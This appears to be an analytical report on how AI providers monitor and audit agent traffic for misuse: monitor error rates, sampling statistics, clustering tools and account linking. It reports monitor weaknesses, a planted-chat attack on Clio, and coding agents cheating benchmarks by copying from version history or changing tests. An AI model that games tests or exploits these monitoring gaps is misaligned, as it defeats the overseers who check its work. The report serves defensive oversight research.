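The Oxford researchers chose 10% because most of their monitors could meet it. Their benchmark is also too small to test rates as low as a large provider needs. The decomposition test has 525 harmless transcripts, so one false alarm gives a rate of 0.19%. To be 95% confident that a monitor's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to see no false alarms in about 3,000 harmless transcripts.

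Real traffic would probably produce fewer than a million false alarms a day, because most of it is easier to clear than a benchmark's harmless examples. All 947 harmless injection transcripts contain an actual attack, which few ordinary runs do. Reflection AI's probe flagged ordinary coding sessions about a tenth as often as difficult harmless transcripts. If the Oxford monitors' false alarm rate also fell tenfold on ordinary traffic, they would still produce 100,000 false alarms a day, ten times what 315 reviewers could handle.

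A monitor with a 10% false positive rate could still be useful as an early layer, since an earlier version of Anthropic's cascade sent about 10% of traffic to its second classifier. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about which kind of monitor to build than about how many cases will reach a person. On injection attacks, the advantage of judging actions is large and appears with every model tested, but the number of alarms depends on traffic that the benchmark does not contain.

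### Auditing only selected actions

Running a language-model monitor on every action is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests a cheaper arrangement in which simple rules decide which actions a language model examines.

The rules check each action before the agent carries it out. Some match a single action, such as a certain type of shell command, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something outside the system. When a rule matches, the software holds the action while an auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the task and the agent's recent activity. The auditor rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records that support its verdict. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run. In deployment, the system would then block the action, shut down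 the agent and save the auditor's explanation as an incident report.

The researchers did not write the rules by hand. They started with one broad rule, which selected any action that could change something or send information out. Another copy of the model then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. They accepted a revision only if it raised this score:

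J = recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × C/C₀

C is the average number of tokens the auditor uses per run, and C₀ is the number it used at the start. They then tested the result on 149 recorded runs (81 unsafe and 68 safe) from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of workplace tasks.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
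| Original rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised system used 69% fewer tokens than auditing everything and halved the false positive rate, but it missed more attacks. Auditing everything caught ten unsafe runs that the revised system missed. In five of them, the rules had not selected the decisive action. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the benchmark had logged by element number, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked on. In the other five, the auditor received the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

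The token savings are more certain than the accuracy figures. The lower false positive rate reflects four false alarms instead of eight. On a separate set of runs, the revised system wrongly flagged 24.2% of safe ones, twice the rate of the original rule. In 14 of its 59 correct detections, the auditing model's safety filters blocked the transcript, which the researchers counted as a flag. Without those, recall could be as low as 55.6%. Any provider that uses a safety-trained model as an auditor faces the same problem, because the model may be unable to assess the transcripts that matter most.

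The researchers also ran two simulated attacks on multi-agent systems, ten times each. The revised system caught all 20 attacks, raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than full auditing. Most of the savings came from harmless runs in which the rules almost never matched. The researchers suggest adding harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which would make the test harder and probably reduce the savings.

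The score J would also need to change before a large provider could use it. It weights a percentage point of recall the same as a percentage point of false positives, which is reasonable when about half the runs are unsafe. But suppose a provider handles 10 million runs a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. A revision that raised recall by ten points and the false positive rate by nine would improve J, but each day it would find only ten more harmful runs and create 900,000 more false alarms.

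### What providers disclose about their own monitors

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how providers screen traffic, finds the same layered pattern at OpenAI. On GPT-5's reasoning models, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user can see the response. The system covers all of those models' traffic, including tool calls. Because the fast classifier detects the topic rather than bad intent, it sends many legitimate biologists' conversations to the second model. This is acceptable as long as the second model can clear them without human review.

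OpenAI has since gone further with GPT-6 Astra, which the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour in every use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. This monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than by its users, but it shows that a provider can monitor all of an agent's activity if it is willing to devote the computing power.

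Google DeepMind uses probes to detect cyber misuse in Gemini. Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5 also start with a probe, and SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that a later stage makes the final decision on whatever the probe flags.

Reflection AI's figures suggest that probes now need little enough computing power to run on long agent sessions. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output speed by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a general-purpose language model reading the text. Both rates may be too high, because the passages were labelled by a language model and Alfano and colleagues left out those it could not label confidently. They also found that training on labelled passages helped the probe locate harm within a run,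 while training on whole-run labels made it better at telling harmful runs from harmless ones. As in the Oxford results, probes that did well at one of these tasks did not always do well at the other.

Providers may accept more false alarms as their models become more capable. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of its stronger cyber abilities, knowing that the classifiers would block some harmless work. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. If investigators receive these flags, their queue could grow even when traffic does not.

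Another difficulty is that some monitors rely on a model's visible reasoning, which is becoming weaker evidence of what the model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute reported this in December 2026, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted the same problem with Astra under some adversarial conditions.

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so a monitor needs access to older ones. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic normally keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect abuse spread over several requests and partly to reduce false positives. An investigator who opens a case more than 30 days after the misuse began may find the early evidence gone.

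Once monitors have filled the queue, someone has to decide which cases to review first. One way to rank them is the risk score that Guru and colleagues applied to banned accounts, which adds separate ratings for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the score zero. That would put an actor who had built working malware but had no known victim at the bottom of the list. Adding the ratings ranks that actor higher, while there may still be time to prevent an attack.

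## Choosing a sample of runs for people to read

Ranking the queue helps only with runs that a monitor has flagged. To find what the monitor missed, reviewers have to read some of the runs it didn't flag. How they choose those runs determines what they are likely to find and what they can conclude if they find nothing.

### What random reading can rule out

Uniform random sampling gives every run the same chance of selection, so the harmful share of the sample is an unbiased estimate of the harmful share of all traffic. It can also turn up any kind of misuse, because it requires no theory of what misuse looks like. However, rare kinds of run seldom appear in the sample. The hypothetical provider from earlier sections handles ten million runs a day, 100 of them harmful. Reviewers who read 3,000 of those runs at random have about a 3% chance of seeing a harmful one.

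Finding nothing still tells them something. If a share p of all runs is harmful, the chance that n random runs include none is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Drug-safety specialists use an approximation called the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small clinical trials. If reviewers read 3,000 runs and find none harmful, the rule of three puts the harmful share below about 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs. At 15 minutes each, that is 75,000 hours of reading, or a month's work for the provider's 315 reviewers. Both limits assume that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. If they recognise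 only half, the limits double.

Checking a monitor's recall this way is even harder. The provider's monitor catches 90 harmful runs a day and misses ten, but the provider doesn't know about those ten. If it reads 3,000 unflagged runs and finds none harmful, it can conclude only that the monitor misses fewer than about 10,000 a day, so recall could be as low as 1%. After 300,000 such runs, the limit falls to about 100 missed runs a day, which puts recall at 47% or higher. Even if the whole team read for a month, it could not confirm the true figure of 90%.

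Random checks work much better when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand the research that AI does for them. If a quarter of the audits would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 1 in 100,000 runs involves misuse, people would have to read about 460,000 runs for the same chance of finding a case. The paper concludes that auditors have to rely on signs of risk when failures are rarer. It also recommends choosing some audits at random or from every part of the organisation, so that trends remain meaningful.

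### Reading more where the risk is higher

In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the traffic into groups and decide how many runs to read from each. Suppose that 100,000 of the day's runs come from new accounts whose agents scan other people's networks, and that this group contains 50 of the day's 100 harmful runs. Reviewers who read 2,000 runs from this group would find one harmful run on average, compared with 0.02 in a uniform sample of the same size.

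This fiftyfold gain helps reviewers find misuse but does little to help them estimate the total. They estimate it by multiplying each group's harmful share by its number of runs and adding the results. If they also read 2,000 of the other 9.9 million runs, they will almost certainly find nothing, but that result would be consistent with up to about 15,000 harmful runs there. An actor who uses an old account and avoids network scans is no easier to find than before.

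Risk-weighted sampling replaces the groups with a sliding scale. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Pinterest uses to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. The system favours items that many people saw and that safety models scored as risky. A provider that counts each run equally can leave out the number of views. The weight of run j, with risk score s_j, is then:

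w_j = s_j^γ + w₀

The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and w₀ is a small minimum weight. The probability p_j that a draw selects run j is run j's weight divided by the sum of all weights.

Because the sample contains too many risky runs, its harmful share overstates the true one. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator corrects this by counting each run in inverse proportion to its probability. If y_i is 1 when the i-th run drawn is harmful and 0 when it is not, the estimated harmful share of all traffic is:

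θ = Σ(y_i / p_i) / Σ(1 / p_i)

This version allows the same run to be drawn more than once. For draws without repeats, the Horvitz–Thompson approach replaces p_i with the probability that the run enters the sample at all.

Suppose the provider gives each run in the high-risk group a weight of 99 and every other run a weight of 1. On average, 4,000 draws then split evenly between the two groups. Each harmful run that reviewers find in the high-risk group counts as about 50 harmful runs, and each one they find elsewhere counts as about 4,950. The estimator is unbiased, so over many samples the estimates average out at the correct total of 100, but a single estimate can be far off. In 99 samples out of 100, there is no harmful run from outside the high-risk group, and the estimate is usually 0, 50 or 100. In the remaining sample, the estimate is about 5,000.

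The minimum weight is essential because no correction can account for runs that had no chance of selection. For the same reason, Pinterest assigns a typical risk score to items that lack one instead of leaving them out.

Weighting by risk score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. But too much weighting makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising γ, which sets the strength of the weighting, from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few unlikely draws dominated the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

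Labelling mistakes can matter more than the sampling, because false alarms outnumber rare misuse here just as they do in the review queue. If 1 in 100,000 runs is misuse, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless runs would overstate the rate about a hundredfold. The provider can correct for this in principle, but only if it knows the labeller's false positive rate extremely precisely. For misuse this rare, investigators need to confirm every apparent case before counting it. Pinterest uses a language model to label its sample and takes no action against users or content based on those labels.

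### When one actor makes many runs

An actor's agents may repeat much the same workflow thousands of times. If reviewers pick accounts first and then read several runs from each, similar runs tell them less than the same number of independent ones would. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard measure of the loss for groups of m:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs reviewers read per account, and ρ is the correlation between runs from the same account. It is 0 if those runs are no more alike than runs from different accounts, and 1 if they are identical in whatever the reviewers are measuring. Dividing the number of readings by the design effect gives the number of independent readings that would produce an equally precise estimate.

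Suppose reviewers read 50 runs from each of 60 accounts, and ρ, the correlation between runs from the same account, is 0.2, near the top of the usual range in educational research. The design effect is 10.8, so the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 280 independent ones. If reviewers find no harmful runs, they can rule out only harmful shares above about 1 in 90, compared with 1 in 1,000 if all 3,000 runs were independent. For copies of one automated workflow, ρ could be close to 1, and the 3,000 runs would provide little more information than 60 independent ones. Reviewers can avoid this loss when estimating a day's rate by drawing individual runs at random from all of that day's traffic.

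Repetition also makes an actor easier to find. If reviewers read a share q of all runs at random, the chance that they read at least one of an actor's k runs is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If people read a random 0.1% of runs, they have a 99% chance of reading at least one run from an actor with 5,000 runs, a 39% chance for an actor with 500, and a 5% chance for an actor with 50. Random sampling is therefore more likely to find actors with many runs, even if others are more dangerous. An actor who does devastating harm in a single run has a one in a thousand chance of having that run read.

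For the invented provider, a 0.1% sample is 10,000 runs a day, which would take up almost the entire review budget. With a 0.01% sample, the chance of reading at least one of the 5,000 runs is 39%, but if an actor kept up 5,000 runs a day for ten days, the chance would again be 99%.

A reviewer may also read one of the actor's runs without recognising it as misuse. If only one in 20 of those runs looks suspicious by itself, reviewers sampling 0.1% of runs have a 22% chance of reading a suspicious one. The operators of GTG-1002 kept individual tasks looking routine. A reviewer who finds an odd but inconclusive run therefore needs to be able to open others from the same account. If the actor has spread the runs over many accounts, investigators have to link those accounts first.

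### Clio and clustering

Software can also group similar activity so that people can examine patterns instead of individual runs. Anthropic built Clio to do this for conversations with Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Another model converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters, and a language model writes a title and description for each cluster. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

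For general research, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information. For safety work, Anthropic omits both steps and lets a small number of authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have cleared them all. The pattern across the accounts showed that they were an automated network, which Anthropic banned.

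Clustering can also expose a monitor's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each cluster with how concerning a separate model rated it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Someone reading at random might go through thousands of conversations before noticing a pattern of mistakes that is immediately visible in a cluster. But the comparison treats the separate model's rating as correct, so it won't reveal mistakes that both models make.

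Clio cannot find a single extreme case, because one conversation does not form a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove something is absent. Long agent runs are probably harder to cluster than chats. A short summary of a 112-turn run may describe the overall task correctly but omit the one step that mattered.

Google has since developed similar systems with formal privacy guarantees. *Urania* (2025) is a counterpart to Clio that uses differential privacy, which limits how far any one record can affect the results. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single record, and let M be the method that analyses them. For every set S of possible results, the method must satisfy:

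P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the results about whether a particular record was in the data. Google has used Urania on real traffic. Its 2026 paper *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* studies how people use its image generator by analysing the text of conversations, not the images.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) produces an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the private data. Analysts can use the table to see how features combine, which Clio's and Urania's clusters do not show directly. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, answers based on SHIP's tables were 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those based on the best earlier method.

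These guarantees suit public research better than misuse investigation. To protect individuals, the methods add random noise to category counts and drop categories below a threshold, but a rare category may be what an investigator is looking for. SHIP uses a language model to suggest categories that the threshold may have removed. The model can suggest familiar kinds of misuse, but probably not one that nobody has thought of.

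Anthropic has instead widened access to Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and the mistake was hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Investigators who rely on clusters face the same problem unless they read some of the transcripts. The pilot also left out API, Team and Enterprise customers, as Anthropic notes in an appendix, so it provides little evidence about agents that run inside customers' own software.

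The privacy of such systems is in dispute. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats written to fall into the same cluster as the patient's. The planted text led the summarising model to reveal the patient's illness. The attack succeeded for up to 65% of the target chats. Anthropic says that outside testers could not identify any users in the pilot's data, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider attackers who plant chats. Someone who can steer a cluster's summary might also be able to make a suspicious cluster look dull to investigators.

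### Hodoscope and comparisons between groups of agents

Another way to find unfamiliar behaviour is to look for actions that are much more common in one group of agents than in others. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that does this in four steps:

1. It splits each transcript into individual actions, and a language model writes two short lines about each one, describing what the agent did and why. Details of the particular project are left out.
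2. It converts the descriptions into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map, so that similar actions sit close together.
3. It estimates how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. It highlights the areas where one group stands out, and a person opens a few actions there and decides whether they are a problem.

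With K groups, the difference for group g at point x is:

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ f_h(x), summed over every other group h

where f is a group's estimated density. The tool can also rank actions for review. It favours those with a large difference that lie far from the ones already on the list, so that reviewers do not read near-copies of the same thing.

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on more than 63,000 actions by coding agents in three tests where cheating was possible. The agents were cheating on benchmarks rather than carrying out a person's harmful instructions, but the reviewer similarly had to find an unknown behaviour among many routine actions.

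In Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a project. The map showed that MiniMax-M2.5 was unusually likely to copy the original code from the project's version history. When the benchmark's maintainers closed this previously unknown loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The other two benchmarks contained cheating that researchers already knew about. ImpossibleBench sets tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by changing the tests. On SWE-bench, iQuest-Coder had used version history in much the same way as MiniMax.

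The table shows how many actions a reviewer had to read, on average, to reach the first confirmed case of cheating:

| Test | Groups compared | With Hodoscope | At random | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 and other models | 1 | 6 | 6 times |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible and ordinary tasks | 4 | 91 | 23 times |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder and four other models | 3 | 29 | 10 times |

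Both the comparison between groups and the short descriptions contributed to these savings. Without the comparison, the first case on ImpossibleBench came at position 62 on average instead of 4. Without the descriptions, the first case on SWE-bench came at position 31 instead of 3. Using older and weaker language models made little difference.

Hodoscope's main advantage is that users don't have to know in advance what is wrong. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the version history, the model described the action as routine and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the loophole. They also added examples found by Hodoscope to several monitors' instructions. This helped weaker models detect cheating but made the strongest one worse, possibly because it focused too much on the examples.

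A provider could use the same method to compare new accounts with established ones, or this week's runs with last week's, though the amount of reading saved would probably differ. Cheating made up roughly 1% or more of the actions in the groups the researchers searched, so even a reviewer who picked actions at random needed to read fewer than 100 on average to find an example. Misuse that occurs in 1 run in 100,000 might not form a visible cluster. The comparison also reveals little about behaviour equally common in every group, and many of the differences it finds are innocent, such as a preference for another way of debugging. The table shows how quickly reviewers find one example, not how many of the harmful runs they would eventually find.

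### Whether to reserve time for unflagged runs

The invented provider's reviewers have time to read 10,090 runs a day, just enough to cover every flagged run. If they spent a tenth of that time on random unflagged runs, they would skip about 1,009 flagged runs a day. About nine of those would be harmful if the reviewers chose which to skip at random. The monitor misses ten harmful runs in ten million, so the reviewers would find a missed one about every 1,000 days.

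So random reading is a very poor way to catch misuse when the monitor works well, but it can reveal that the monitor has failed badly. If a new kind of misuse made up 1 in 1,000 unflagged runs, the same reviewers would come across it about once a day, even if the flagged queue looked normal. A full year without finding any would limit missed misuse to about 1 in 120,000 unflagged runs. Reviewers cannot get this check by choosing runs on risk scores alone, because a run that the monitor misjudges may also have a low score.

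Tax authorities face a similar choice. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits suspicious returns to recover money and a separate random sample of about 15,000 a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used past audits to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year:

| How the returns were chosen | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits with little or no change |
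|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Risk-weighted | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first three methods recovered similar amounts, within the margin of error. Reserving a tenth of the audits for random selection (the mixed method) cut the bias by a factor of more than 2.5 with little or no loss. Risk weighting removed nearly all the bias, but its estimates varied so much that any single one was less reliable. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 10% for the mixed method, 19% for pure targeting and 31% for risk weighting.

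Reading random samples is less useful for AI traffic than the comparison with tax audits implies. Almost half of the random tax audits led to a correction of at least $200, so even a small sample contained many examples for training the prediction model. A random sample of agent runs would contain almost no misuse, but it could still be used to train a monitor to recognize ordinary traffic, which could help reduce false alarms.

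Privacy is the strongest objection to reading runs at random. Almost all the runs that reviewers opened would belong to innocent people, and agent transcripts can contain a company's private code or emails from people who have never used the model. Critics of random tax audits similarly object to the burden on honest taxpayers. Anthropic tells users that Clio's aggregate analysis gives its employees no access to raw conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe safety work in which designated staff could read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. Random sampling would go further than either by letting staff read unflagged runs.

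But reading only flagged runs also exposes mostly innocent people, since nearly all flags are false alarms. Unlike random selection, a flag gives the provider a specific reason to look, which it can explain to the customer. Restricting random reading to customers who consent would answer part of the objection, but it would ruin the sample, because actors with something to hide could refuse.

A language model could do most of the random reading instead. Suppose it reads 300,000 unflagged runs and passes the most suspicious 1% to people, who find no misuse. If the model would have passed on 90% of any harmful runs, the result limits the share of unflagged runs that are harmful to about 1 in 90,000. People spend 750 hours reading instead of 75,000, and no person reads the other 297,000 runs. The 90% could be too high, because an actor who can fool the provider's monitor may be able to fool the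 second model too, so people still need to check some of the runs it clears.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers methods for choosing which of an AI system's decisions an expert should check, with a guaranteed limit on errors. These methods could help decide which of the model's clearances people review. The rule of three assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but investigators follow leads and stop when they find something. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides statistical tests that remain valid when auditors change course or stop early, though its experiments used an automated auditor instead of people.

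Reserving perhaps a few percent of the review budget for random reading seems worthwhile if a model reads the runs first and people see only those it cannot clear. The provider would have to protect this reserve, because random reading will nearly always look less productive than working through the queue. Even the IRS, which is legally required to estimate unpaid tax, had been shrinking its random sample when Henderson and colleagues wrote, and was under pressure to cut it further.

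## Linking many accounts, stolen keys and resellers to one actor

When reviewers find a harmful run, the provider's records show which account it ran under. But that account may be one of thousands the actor uses, or it may belong to a customer who knows nothing about the run. Banning it could leave the actor almost unaffected or punish a victim.

### Stolen keys

In the case that Anthropic calls GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole API keys for AI models while breaking into companies' systems. They used one of those keys for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed a blockchain-based identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit. One operator also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards. A stolen key lets attackers use AI models without paying and helps hide who they are, because the provider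 records the activity under the key owner's account.

A French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. If a customer makes 100,000 requests a day and a thief adds 500, the total rises by only half a percent, probably less than its usual daily variation. The content of the requests may be more revealing. An account that runs a shop's customer-service chatbot has no obvious reason to scan other companies' networks, although a security firm's account might.

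Once investigators suspect theft, they have to separate the thief's runs from the customer's. Both use the same key, so an identifier for each agent would help. Cancelling the key stops the thief without closing the customer's account, but it may not work for long. Anthropic describes malware that stays on a victim's device and sends the attacker each new login after the victim resets the old one.

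### Resellers and pools of accounts

Actors can also buy access from third parties. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a black market in stolen API keys and a toolkit called Xanthorox, whose sellers advertised it as their own privately hosted AI for writing malware. Xanthorox actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it had linked to the toolkit, but those accounts might not have identified the buyers.

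In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers linked to China had tried to use a script that automatically registers premium AI accounts and then cancels them. Another group pooled Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts. If one company bans an account, the group can keep using the others.

The largest documented account pools come from distillation campaigns, in which AI companies secretly train on a competitor's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In its September report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That averages about 1.6 million a day, with a reported peak of nearly three million. Any customers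 Anthropic linked to these campaigns by mistake would inflate both totals.

Individual accounts can look unremarkable even in a huge campaign. Dividing Anthropic's figures for four of the companies gives these rough averages:

| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
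| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 280 |
| Alibaba | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | peak day | 860 |

A typical Claude Code session involves about 40 actions, so an account making 6 or 13 requests a day may look less busy than an ordinary developer's. Banning such accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

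A reseller's account may carry requests from many unrelated people. One network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Some of the people behind these requests did not know they were using Claude. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Moonshot forwarded this request through an account in a reseller's network. Investigators could justify banning the account for fraud without knowing any of this, but they could not say who was responsible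 for the surveillance until they had distinguished the customer from Moonshot and the reseller.

### How investigators link accounts

Anthropic tries to trace a reseller's traffic to a particular organisation so that it can act against the whole campaign. To do this, investigators look for things that accounts have in common:

- **Payment.** DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods.
- **Device.** Browser and hardware details can show that several accounts use the same computer, although Google has found actors using software that disguises these details.
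- **Network.** Anthropic compares IP addresses and other traces of the infrastructure that accounts use.
- **Timing.** DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, apparently to spread the work among them.
- **Text.** Variations of one prompt may arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

Evidence from outside the provider can also help link accounts to an actor. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI (2025) also linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their activities on Telegram, and concluded that one operator was managing several of the accounts.

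Exact text matches can connect an AI account to social media accounts. In an operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, a ChatGPT user generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The matches are strong evidence that the posts had a common source, but OpenAI could not establish how the text reached those accounts. One person might run all six, or a supplier might provide posts to several customers.

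Most signals also have innocent explanations. Colleagues may share a payment card, thousands of students may share a university's network, and strangers may copy the same popular prompt. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch soon after a release, so this pattern would be weak evidence on its own. Anthropic also had request metadata and infrastructure traces, and it checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

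Investigators can weigh a signal by comparing how often it appears in the two kinds of pair. Let m be the chance that two accounts with the same actor share the signal, and u the chance that two unrelated accounts do. If the signals are independent, then:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

For example, suppose the odds that two suspicious accounts belong to the same actor start at 1:1,000. If 50% of same-actor pairs share a network and 1% of unrelated pairs do, a shared network multiplies the odds by 50, to 1:20. If 30% of same-actor pairs share a payment card and only 0.01% of unrelated pairs do, a shared card multiplies the odds by another 3,000, to 150:1.

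A reseller may supply the network, the payment card and the software together, so two unrelated customers could match on all three. Multiplying the ratios as if these matches were independent would make it seem nearly certain that the customers are the same actor, when the evidence shows only that they share a reseller.

Investigators can then draw the accounts as a graph, with a point for each account and a line for each link. The simplest way to form groups is to put two accounts together whenever a chain of links connects them. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, all three belong to one group even though A and C have nothing in common. This can reveal accounts that an actor has kept apart, but a mistake in one link affects every account connected to it.

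### How false links spread

A thousand accounts form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If a linking method wrongly connects 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs, it creates about 50 false links. Each could join an innocent customer to an offender.

The damage depends on where the false links fall. Suppose one actor controls 100 of the accounts, investigators have linked all 100 correctly, and false links fall at random among the remaining pairs. The actor's accounts form 90,000 pairs with the other 900, so about nine innocent accounts get a false link to the actor. Together, those nine have about one false link to another innocent account, which brings the total number of innocent accounts tied to the actor to about ten.

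The problem grows much faster than the number of accounts:

| Accounts compared | Pairs | False links | Innocent accounts grouped with the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 50 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | about 5,000 | about 1,250 |
| 20,000 | about 200 million | about 20,000 | about 16,000 |

At 10,000 accounts, the average innocent account has about one false link, so chains of false links become long. At 20,000, roughly the size of the reseller network that Anthropic described, false links join most accounts into a single group. A false-link rate that is tolerable in a small investigation is therefore too high for a search of the provider's whole customer base.

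Requiring two independent signals greatly reduces false links. If each wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs, both do so for only 1 in 100 million, which would produce about two false links among 20,000 accounts. But investigators would also miss more real links. If each signal appears in 60% of same-actor pairs, both appear in only 36%. An actor with 100 accounts would still be easy to group, because each account would link to about 36 others. An actor with two accounts would escape linking 64% of the time, and one extra account can be enough for someone dangerous, as the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case showed.

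Investigators can also refuse to follow long chains, or read some runs from each account before acting. At 15 minutes per account, reading runs would take about 28 hours for the group of 110 and about 340 hours for the group of 1,350. But a few harmless runs would not clear an account that mixes a thief's or reseller's traffic with other people's.

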